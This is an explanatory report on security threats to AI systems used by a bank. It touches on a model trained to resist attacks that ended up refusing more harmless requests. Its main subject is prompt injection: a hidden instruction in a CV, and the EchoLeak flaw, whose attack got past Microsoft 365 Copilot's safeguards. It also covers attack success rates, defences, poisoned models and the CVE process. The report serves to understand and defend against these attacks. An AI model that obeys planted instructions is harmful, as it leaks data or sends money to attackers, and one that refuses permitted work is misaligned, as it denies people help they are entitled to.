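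In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority said that a large language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model does not fall under the GDPR. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting such data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. It told authorities to consider, among other evidence, the model's resistance to membership inference, attribute inference, inversion and the repetition of training text.

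The IMF paper's remark therefore needs qualifying, at least in Europe. The law can cover these attacks, but the Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and left the decision to case-by-case assessment. A bank that cannot show that its model is anonymous may have to treat it like a file of customer records, and perhaps remove a customer's data from it on request. The only sure way to remove the data is to retrain the model without them. Approximate "machine unlearning" methods take less computation, but they give weaker guarantees that the data no longer influence the model.

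## What changes when a language model reads untrusted text and can act?

The bank's letter-reading assistant can disclose records it looks up, as well as anything it has memorised. Customers write the letters, and the assistant may follow instructions in them. This is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it was given only to process.

### One sequence of tokens

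The model receives the bank's instructions (I) and a customer's letter (L) as a single sequence of tokens, so the probabilities it calculates, P(next token | I, L), depend on both. Developers put special markers between the instructions and the letter, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to text after one marker than after another, but this can fail on an input that differs from the training examples.

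In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't notice the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

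This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something the system will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the system. Which kind a bank should worry about depends on who uses the assistant. An employee gains nothing by attacking an assistant that manages her own email, since it can only do what she can already do, but anyone who can send her an email is a potential attacker. With a public chatbot, the customer may be the attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both kinds and mentions a case that is hard to assign to either, in which an honest user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

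### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. Programs use SQL, a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, a program combines its own commands with text a visitor typed into a web form, and the database runs part of that text as a command.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, such as `SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`, and sends the text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database only compares the text with the names in the table, whatever the text contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

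He considers the comparison with prompt injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. Current language models have no such gap for the letter, and it is hard to see how they could. A database can compare a name without interpreting it, but the bank uses a language model because it interprets the letter, and the reply should depend on what the letter means. The model should even treat some letters as instructions, such as a customer's request for a statement by post.

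David C writes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. His reasoning is about the current kind of model, and he does not claim to have proved that a fix is impossible.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair such a program by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't do this reliably, because requests from different sources, such as a bank and its customer, are part of the same sequence when it chooses an action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

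### The harm depends on what the model can reach

Suppose the bank's assistant at first reads customers' emails and summarises them for a clerk. The bank then lets it access accounts, then send replies, and finally start payments such as refunds.

| New ability | Worst result of an injected email |
|---|---|
| Summarise emails | The clerk reads a false summary |
| Look up any account | The summary also contains other customers' data, but only the clerk sees it |
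| Send replies | The attacker receives other customers' data |
| Start payments | The attacker receives money |

Data theft becomes possible at the third step, when the assistant can access private data, read untrusted text and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft but may not protect the payments, because an attacker who wants money needs only an assistant that reads untrusted text and has a payment tool.

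The bank's access controls would not stop either attack, since the assistant is allowed to look up accounts and start payments. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," a researcher at the security company Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026). An agent's tools can also supply untrusted text. Ox Security examined MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents, and found prompt injection or tampered tool instructions in 22% of those it flagged as suspicious. The company sells security products, and the figure does not show how common such servers are overall.

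Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, met all three of Willison's conditions. It can draw on a company's emails, stored files and chats, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and outsiders can send emails to the company. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The flaw let an attacker make Copilot disclose internal data by sending a single email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything.

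*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a series of safeguards, including a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions, a rule for removing links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited which sites a page could contact. Each is designed to catch a symptom of an injection, but none stops the model from treating an email's text as an instruction.

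Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and had fixed it by June 2025. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence criminals had used the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not that anyone suffered a loss.

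### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with several model developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

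These percentages include attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, about 13% succeeded. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would usually lack, but they could not continue an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

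The system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives newer figures. They come from tests using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so this difference did not favour Claude.

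Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so it also measured how well attackers do when they refine their attacks. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All models used extended reasoning.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
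| Using a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, attacks with the same overall success rate would have broken about 27. The successes were therefore concentrated in fewer scenarios, and an attacker who finds a weak one will succeed much more often than 0.56% of the time. The test may understate how vulnerable Opus 5 is, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

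*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, calls the browser result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Ten attempts per scenario is also few. On the same test without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 9 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 and 71 against Claude Mythos 5, two other Anthropic models, so a bank can't assume that one model is robust because a related one is.

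An attack success rate for a model means little unless the developer also reports the setting and the number of attempts. In February 2026, attackers who targeted Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

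Not all developers publish this much. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to other services, and only attacks OpenAI already knew about. The card also gave a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of attackers' success rate. A bank that wants to compare suppliers would have to run its own tests.

### Making the model harder to fool

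Developers can train a model to put its operator's instructions above anything it finds in an email or on a web page. They give it tasks with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring those instructions. The company Reflection trained its Beam model on such tasks, among many others, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The safety training made the model refuse harmful requests more often, but it also made it comply with 10.5% fewer harmless ones. A later training stage reversed most of that loss. These results cover the safety training as a whole, not just the tasks with planted instructions, but too much caution would also be a problem for the bank's assistant, which could end up refusing ordinary letters.

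Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers from three universities retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks failed in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, while the version trained on 4,282 failed in at most 11. The researchers suspect that the larger set was mostly rewordings of a few attacks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons.

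The team then built a training method, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against agents trained this way. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The smaller of these agents also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so this kind of training does not have to make a model less useful.

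Marking untrusted text takes less effort. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to distinguish such text from instructions, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports, and David C notes that even enclosing it in simple tags can help. Marking helps the model recognise where the untrusted text begins and ends, but the model still has to follow the rule it has learned about marked text.

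Filters examine text before the model acts on it. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that use a trained classifier recognise more variants, but they can make the agent much less useful. PromptGuard, one such filter, discards any email or document it flags, along with any information the agent needed from it. In one of the tests that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack.

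Anthropic's strongest safeguard has one layer that checks the text coming in and another that checks the actions going out. If the layers failed independently and each stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would get through both. Their failures are no longer independent when an attacker searches for a text that defeats both, as EchoLeak's discoverers did with several safeguards in a row. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published filters and training-based defences.

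### Limiting what the assistant can do

The alternative is to assume that injections will sometimes succeed and to design the system so that a successful one can do little harm. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The bank would not let a stranger start payments, so it should not let a model reading a stranger's email start them either.

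Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply a similar principle. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The bank's assistant might send a dispute form, open a case or pass the email to a clerk. An email containing injected instructions could at worst trigger the wrong action, so each action must be safe for any sender to trigger. But the assistant could no longer write a reply explaining what happened to a particular payment.

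A more flexible design makes the assistant plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a clerk asks it to refund the payment that a customer complains about in an email. The assistant commits to reading the email, finding the payment and sending a refund. The email can't add another step, such as looking up a different customer's account. But if the plan takes the amount and the account number from the email, an attacker who wrote the email still controls both.

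The bank can also divide the work between two models. A quarantined model without tools reads the email and stores the account number in a variable. A privileged model with tools uses the variable but never sees its contents, so instructions in the email can't reach it. However, an attacker who writes the email can still put his own account number in it.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, took this approach further in 2025. Their privileged model writes a short program for the task, which shows where each value comes from and where it goes. Ordinary software can then apply rules to these values, such as never sending a payment to an account number taken from an email. The rule holds even if the email completely controls the output of the model that read it. This technique is called information-flow control, and Microsoft's FIDES design also uses it.

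For refunds, the bank doesn't need most of this machinery. Its payment software could accept only a transaction number from the assistant and enforce three conditions: the transaction belongs to the customer who wrote, the money goes back to the account it came from, and the refund does not exceed the original amount. An attacker whose account has three eligible payments of $200, $350 and $600 could then get at most $1,150, whatever his email says. He could also have tried to get that money by lying in an ordinary letter. Because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, the bank would still have to verify who sent the message, for example by accepting requests only through its own app.

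These limits make the assistant less useful. Under the rule about account numbers, it can't pay a new supplier from an emailed invoice, even a genuine one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and concludes that most do not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way, and that 33 of the 41 need additional computation. *SPIDES* (2026), an information-flow design for browser agents, raised the estimated cost per task from between $0.17 and $0.66 to between $0.37 and $1.42, depending on the model. For a bank, paying about twice as much per email may matter less than having to send every unusual request to a clerk.

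The bank could instead let the assistant propose any payment and have a clerk confirm each one. This keeps the assistant flexible but depends on the clerk's attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If one proposed payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, the clerk has to spot it among 1,999 legitimate ones. Information-flow control can make this easier. The software could ask for confirmation only when the payee's account number came from an email, so the clerk would have fewer payments to check and would know what to look for.

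## How do these threats differ from traditional cyber risk?

Comiter calls attacks on AI "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. David C's doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed is one case of this wider claim. If the claim holds, the bank cannot simply hand its fraud model to the team that patches its servers.

### A flaw without a mistake

Comiter argues that traditional attacks exploit bugs or human mistakes in code, whereas attacks on AI exploit the way current methods learn. Models learn patterns that work well but break easily, everything they learn comes from their data, and the most widely used models are too opaque to audit. These weaknesses would exist even if the programmer made no mistakes, so there is no bug to patch.

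Opacity is the least important difference, because it makes a model's weaknesses harder to find but does not create them. The toy fraud model has only three parameters, which anyone can read, and a thief can still get a stolen card past it by keeping foreign payments below $651.

To security specialists, a vulnerability can also exist without a programming mistake. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and the cause may be a design decision or a change in the environment. The paper distinguishes flaws in one machine's configuration, in a program, in a protocol that many programs follow, and in an algorithm. Algorithm flaws are rare in traditional computing. The latest one it mentions is in MD5, a method for computing a file's fingerprint,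 which became open to practical attacks around 2008 even where programmers had implemented it perfectly.

Traditional systems can also have flaws without anyone having made a mistake, but MD5's users could switch to a better fingerprint. No known learning method does the fraud model's job without errors that a thief could find. The bank trains a model because it cannot write down which payments are fraudulent. A programmer can call any deviation from a program's specification a bug, but the fraud model's only specification is a set of labelled payments, which does not determine the right answer for payments unlike them.

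Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptography offers. Cryptography is an unusually demanding comparison, though, and most of the bank's ordinary software has no such proofs either. But programmers do have methods that rule out whole classes of flaw in ordinary software, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. The nearest equivalent for a model is a robustness certificate, which covers only small changes to an input.

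### Testing the four differences

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme held a workshop on how AI flaws relate to ordinary software flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusions and describes four differences between the two kinds of flaw.

**Flaws arise from the training data and the algorithm together.** Developers often cannot predict these flaws before training, and they cannot test every input afterwards. Traditional software can also have too many inputs to test, since a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. The role of the data is more unusual. In the earlier backdoor example, the same training code gives the merchant string a weight of zero on clean records and −4 on poisoned ones, so a reviewer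 could read every line of that code and find nothing wrong.

**A patch may require retraining, or may not exist.** Retraining can be expensive and can make the model worse for honest users. Suppose the bank raises the toy model's weight for foreign merchants from 1.5 to 2 to stop thieves from making $650 foreign payments. The limit falls from $651 to about $401. If 1,000 payments a month fall between the two limits and 80 of them are fraudulent, refusing them all saves 80 × $180 = $14,400 on the fraudulent payments but costs 920 × $20 = $18,400 on the honest ones. The bank loses $4,000 a month from the change, and the thieves can switch to payments of $400. Software patches sometimes break things too, but they usually remove behaviour that no honest user wanted.

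**Flaws may be short-lived or local to one version.** If a bank retrains its model every month, or several offices adapt their own copies, an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another. This is compatible with Comiter's point that attacks developed on a copy of a model often work on the original, because a particular input can stop working while the model remains open to others. If retraining lowers the foreign limit to $630, a thief's usual $640 payment fails, but the thief can search for the new limit. Online software also changes often, so this difference is one of degree.

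**It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability.** Musser and colleagues give the example of someone wearing sunglasses, which makes face recognition harder but would not normally count as an attack. They concede that the problem may not be unique to AI. The bank faces it because a thief and an honest customer can send identical $640 payments. A thief who stays below the threshold is also exploiting an error rate the bank accepted when it chose that threshold.

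Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave more systems with known flaws in use, and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

### The case that this is ordinary software security

Participants in the same workshop did not want a separate security process for AI. Musser and colleagues write that attacks on AI are in many senses not new, because people have been trying to evade spam filters and manipulate recommendation algorithms for decades. Analysts can use standard risk frameworks to assess such attacks, and participants thought existing systems for identifying, scoring and disclosing flaws were probably broad enough to cover many of these attacks. But they warned organisations against giving the work to existing security teams without extra training.

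Attackers have long evaded machine-learning models. Many spam filters were models fitted to data, and no patch ever stopped spammers from evading them, so the history of spam does not show that the problem resembles a software bug. Email providers have still used these filters, and a bank can likewise use a fraud model that fraudsters can evade if the losses stay tolerable.

A better argument for the sceptics is that attackers often do not need to fool the model. Someone who breaks into the bank's server can change a refusal to an approval. A memory bug in the software that runs the model might let an attacker alter fields such as the account's past disputes, which a card thief cannot normally change.

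Public records of flaws seem to support this view. The main catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. Only 0.52% of all entries, or roughly 670, involved adversarial attacks of the kind NIST classifies. But the list was designed for flaws in software products, so a low count of other flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.

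NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the CVE list should mostly continue to cover flaws in software rather than in models. It says that a model that misjudges a crafted input is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect hostile queries. It also argues that an identifier for one model would only restate that all models are susceptible. The article accepts deliberately poisoned training data as a possible exception, because a specific file then contains a reproducible backdoor. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and also releases software and models, so it has an interest in how blame is assigned.

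Its argument fits the partner firm that queries the fraud model through an API, since the bank can limit the queries or withhold the scores. It fits card payments less well, because the bank has to accept payments from strangers, and its application cannot distinguish a thief's $640 payment from an honest one any better than the model can. For these payments, assigning the fault to the application changes who is responsible for it without fixing it.

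Other companies want the catalogue to adapt. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program in its post *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a position that avoids the dispute about mechanisms by treating a command that leaks sensitive data as a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This is a good rule for deciding what to report, but the mechanism still matters to whoever fixes the vulnerability.

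### Following a flaw from discovery to repair

In the traditional process, someone discovers a flaw, it gets an identifier and a severity score, the vendor issues a patch, and users verify that the patch works. Much of this depends on the identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that scanning tools typically look up a program's version and list the identifiers that apply to it. When US government rules require patches for all "known" vulnerabilities, agencies usually take "known" to mean having a CVE identifier.

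Some AI flaws fit this process well. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), covers a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The entry lists the affected versions, including 17.8 releases before 17.8.2, so a customer running 17.8.1 can tell that they need to update. However, these version numbers refer to GitLab's software, not to a language model.

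A classifier that attackers can fool fits the system for reporting software flaws much less well than an ordinary software bug does. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles reports of software flaws, published a note on neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to lower the loss. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence such a classifier's inputs can make it give arbitrary wrong answers. The note has no CVE identifier, and CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no specific product. The severity score is 0 only because all the fields used to calculate it are blank. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution but recommended adversarial training as a partial defence.

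#### Identifier

The current CVE rules would still exclude the bank's fraud model. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. They prohibit basing the decision to assign an identifier solely on a product's use of AI, and they allow identifiers for flaws that have no fix. But under these rules, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a fraud model is a clear case of such detection. The rules also advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as a model the bank built for itself. This makes sense for a public catalogue because no other bank could act on the entry, but the bank has to keep its own list of its models' weaknesses.

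A poisoned model that people can download has a better chance of receiving an identifier, because the rules allow one for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, including one with a backdoor. Users could then check whether they have the bad file and delete it. But someone must first discover the poisoning, which is difficult because ordinary tests may show nothing wrong.

#### Severity score

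The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. If a flaw affects only the vulnerable component, version 3.1 adds two numbers, caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The first formula multiplies values for the attacker's position (AV), the attack's complexity (AC), the privileges it needs (PR) and whether another user must do something (UI). The second combines the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

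Suppose an analyst scores the evasion of the fraud model as a remote attack that needs no privileges and affects only integrity. If the analyst rates the attack as simple and the integrity loss as low, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 and impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, for a score of 5.3. Rating the loss as high raises the score to 7.5. Rating the attack as complex and the loss as low gives 3.7. The formula has no term for the attack's success rate, although a bank would care whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

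*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that organisations may score the same flaw differently, and that scores must be updated manually when circumstances change. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change as a model learns, with separate measures of its susceptibility to poisoning, inversion and adversarial examples. *CORTEX* (2025) criticises CVSS for lacking adjustments for AI and proposes its own composite score. These shortcomings are real, but scoring is not the step where the vulnerability-management process fails. Inconsistent scoring affects ordinary software too, and Microsoft was able to score EchoLeak at 9.3 with the existing system.

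#### Patch and verification

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the flaw's impact. The bank can fix a poisoned fraud model by retraining it on records from before the tampering, much as it would restore a server from a backup, but it has to know when the tampering began. The only complete fix for a model that attackers can evade is to stop using it.

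An engineer can often confirm that a software patch removed the reported flaw, but nobody can confirm that retraining removed a large model's tendency to misjudge crafted inputs. After a patch, a tester can rerun the attack, and a programmer can read the changed lines to check that the faulty step is gone. Patches can still be incomplete, and the CVE rules provide for that. Rerunning an old attack on a retrained model shows only that this attack now fails. If 1,000 new attempts of the same kind also fail, the success rate for that kind is probably below about 0.3%, but an attacker may try a different kind of attack.

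### What had changed by 2026

The catalogues have adapted mainly to flaws in AI applications. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion list of types of flaw, gained an entry for prompt injection in 2024. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) page, an AI working group gave feedback on the entry. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from October describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. The working group that drafted the playbook emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI, but it was about using AI to find software flaws, which was increasing the number of reports that people had to check.

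Developers decide for themselves which flaws receive CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour. Leaving out server flaws is understandable, because customers cannot patch OpenAI's servers. But a bank that rents a model may still need to know that a flaw affected last month's answers, and it often won't find that flaw in the CVE list.

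Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. The policies were more welcoming to some reports than to others:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
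| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Vendors do not seem to reject every flaw specific to models, although the numbers are small. Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said researchers could not reproduce the problem consistently. Only two said they could not patch it. Of 33 reward programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for traditional flaws.

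### Differences of kind and of degree

Threats to models differ in kind from traditional ones where a traditional security step has no working equivalent for models, and in degree where the step is only harder or less reliable. By this standard, the access an attacker needs differs only in degree. Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on models may not involve the "unauthorized access" on which much of the main US anti-hacking law depends, but flooding a website with traffic does not require breaking into it either. Musser and colleagues also think malicious attacks on AI are probably illegal under other laws, and they advise against passing a new one.

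The difference is less clear for detection and evidence. Comiter says it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether an opaque model is under attack or just performing badly, and Musser and colleagues add that many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack. An evasion leaves behind a payment record that looks ordinary, but so does an employee who misuses legitimate access to the bank's systems, and investigators have ways to deal with that. Even undetectable backdoors have a counterpart in ordinary software, where a programmer could hide the same kind of signature check.

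| | Ordinary software flaw | Evadable model | Poisoned model | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Usually an error in code, design or configuration | Correct code learned patterns that an attacker can exploit | Correct code learned from corrupted data, or someone changed the parameters | Kind: the flaw need not appear in any line of code |
| Access needed | Anything from a public interface to administrator rights | Often only the ability to submit inputs | Influence over training data, or write access to the model | Degree |
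| Detection | Scanners find known flaws; testing and code review find some new ones | Easy to demonstrate in tests, hard to spot in one live input | Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it | Degree |
| Repair | A patch usually removes the faulty code | Mitigation, often at a cost to honest users | Retraining on clean data, if the bank can identify them | Kind for evasion, degree for poisoning |
| Proof of repair | Rerun the attack and inspect the changed code | Test new attacks, or certify resistance to small changes | Retrain from trusted data; testing alone cannot rule out a backdoor | Kind for large models |
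| Spread | One attack often works on every copy of a version | Attacks transfer unevenly between similar models | Copies contain the backdoor, and adapted versions may keep it | Degree |
| Evidence left | Log-ins, altered files or malicious code, unless the intruder removes them | Inputs and decisions that may look ordinary | Poisoned records or altered files, if the bank kept them | Degree |

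## How often do such attacks happen outside the laboratory?

When a cardholder disputes a payment that the fraud model approved, the bank learns that the model was wrong, but not whether the thief had worked out how to fool it. Even the victims of attacks on models may therefore fail to count them. The number of publicly known attacks is a product of three quantities:

known attacks = attacks × share that victims notice × share of those that become public.

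Public databases include only the attacks that victims noticed and that became public, so they can't show how many occurred in total. Ten known attacks could mean 20 in total, if victims notice half and all of those become public, or 1,000, if victims notice a tenth and a tenth of those become public. Anonymous surveys can largely account for attacks that victims keep quiet about, and researchers who examine a live system's inputs can find some attacks that nobody noticed.

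### What the public records contain

*Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. One is a set of 32 security incidents that Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) assembled for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. The table shows seven of the nine, with entry counts from 25 June 2025.

| Collection | Run by | Entries | Where entries come from |
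|---|---|---:|---|
| OECD incident monitor (AIM) | Governments | over 4,500 | Research papers, media |
| AIRD | Company | over 2,000 | Submissions |
| huntr | Company | over 1,500 | Submissions |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | over 1,000 | Research papers, media |
| AVID | Non-profit | 53 | Research papers, media |
| Grosse and colleagues | Academics | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Government-funded body | 31 | Research papers, media |

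The large collections mostly record things other than real-world attacks on machine-learning systems. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database also cover ethical failures with no attacker and cases in which someone used AI to harm others. AIRD covers only AI security and has 2,000 entries, but Bieringer and colleagues describe it as having few incidents. Submissions to huntr are security flaws, which may never have been used against anyone. The CVE list, where filing is voluntary and unpaid, also records flaws whether or not they had a victim. EchoLeak, for instance, has a CVE identifier but no known victim.

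Security specialists cite ATLAS more readily than any other collection as proof that attacks on AI happen. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, keeps this catalogue of attack techniques and case studies. However, some of the case studies are exercises. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that ATLAS accepted a scenario that iProov, an identity-verification company, developed with its own team of test attackers.

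*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, examines eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. It leaves out cases without independent documentation and cases that relied on human effort alone. Three of the eight were academic experiments on a translation service, a face-recognition system and a voice check. In three more, outsiders found a weakness and told the company. These weaknesses were in an antivirus product, a spam filter, and a badly configured server that exposed a face-recognition company's training data. The seventh was Google's complaint in 2011 that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results, which Microsoft disputed. The eighth was the only case in which criminals attacked a working system for money.

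### The tax-office fraud

According to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), two people in China got into a local government's tax system by defeating its face-recognition check. They set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients through the system. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

The pair used deepfakes to make the faces in stolen photographs of other people respond as a live person would. A virtual-camera app then sent the generated video to the face check in place of real camera footage. The system accepted the video and let them act under the stolen identities.

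The evidence for the details is weaker than the frequent retelling suggests. MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million, and Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, say that the attackers invoiced the government rather than supposed clients. None of these accounts explains where the sum comes from. It could be the face value of the invoices, which may be much more than the two people kept. The accounts are probably not independent either. *Deepfake results in the theft of $77 million* attributes the report of the case to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company.

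AVID classifies the fraud as an adversarial example. This fits only partly, because the model that compared faces may have identified the face correctly. The system failed because it accepted a video as a live person in front of a camera. The criminals also used AI as a tool to make the video, and stole identities by ordinary means. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints would have made the fraud much harder. They think that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been better still, and they do not list a better face-recognition model as a remedy.

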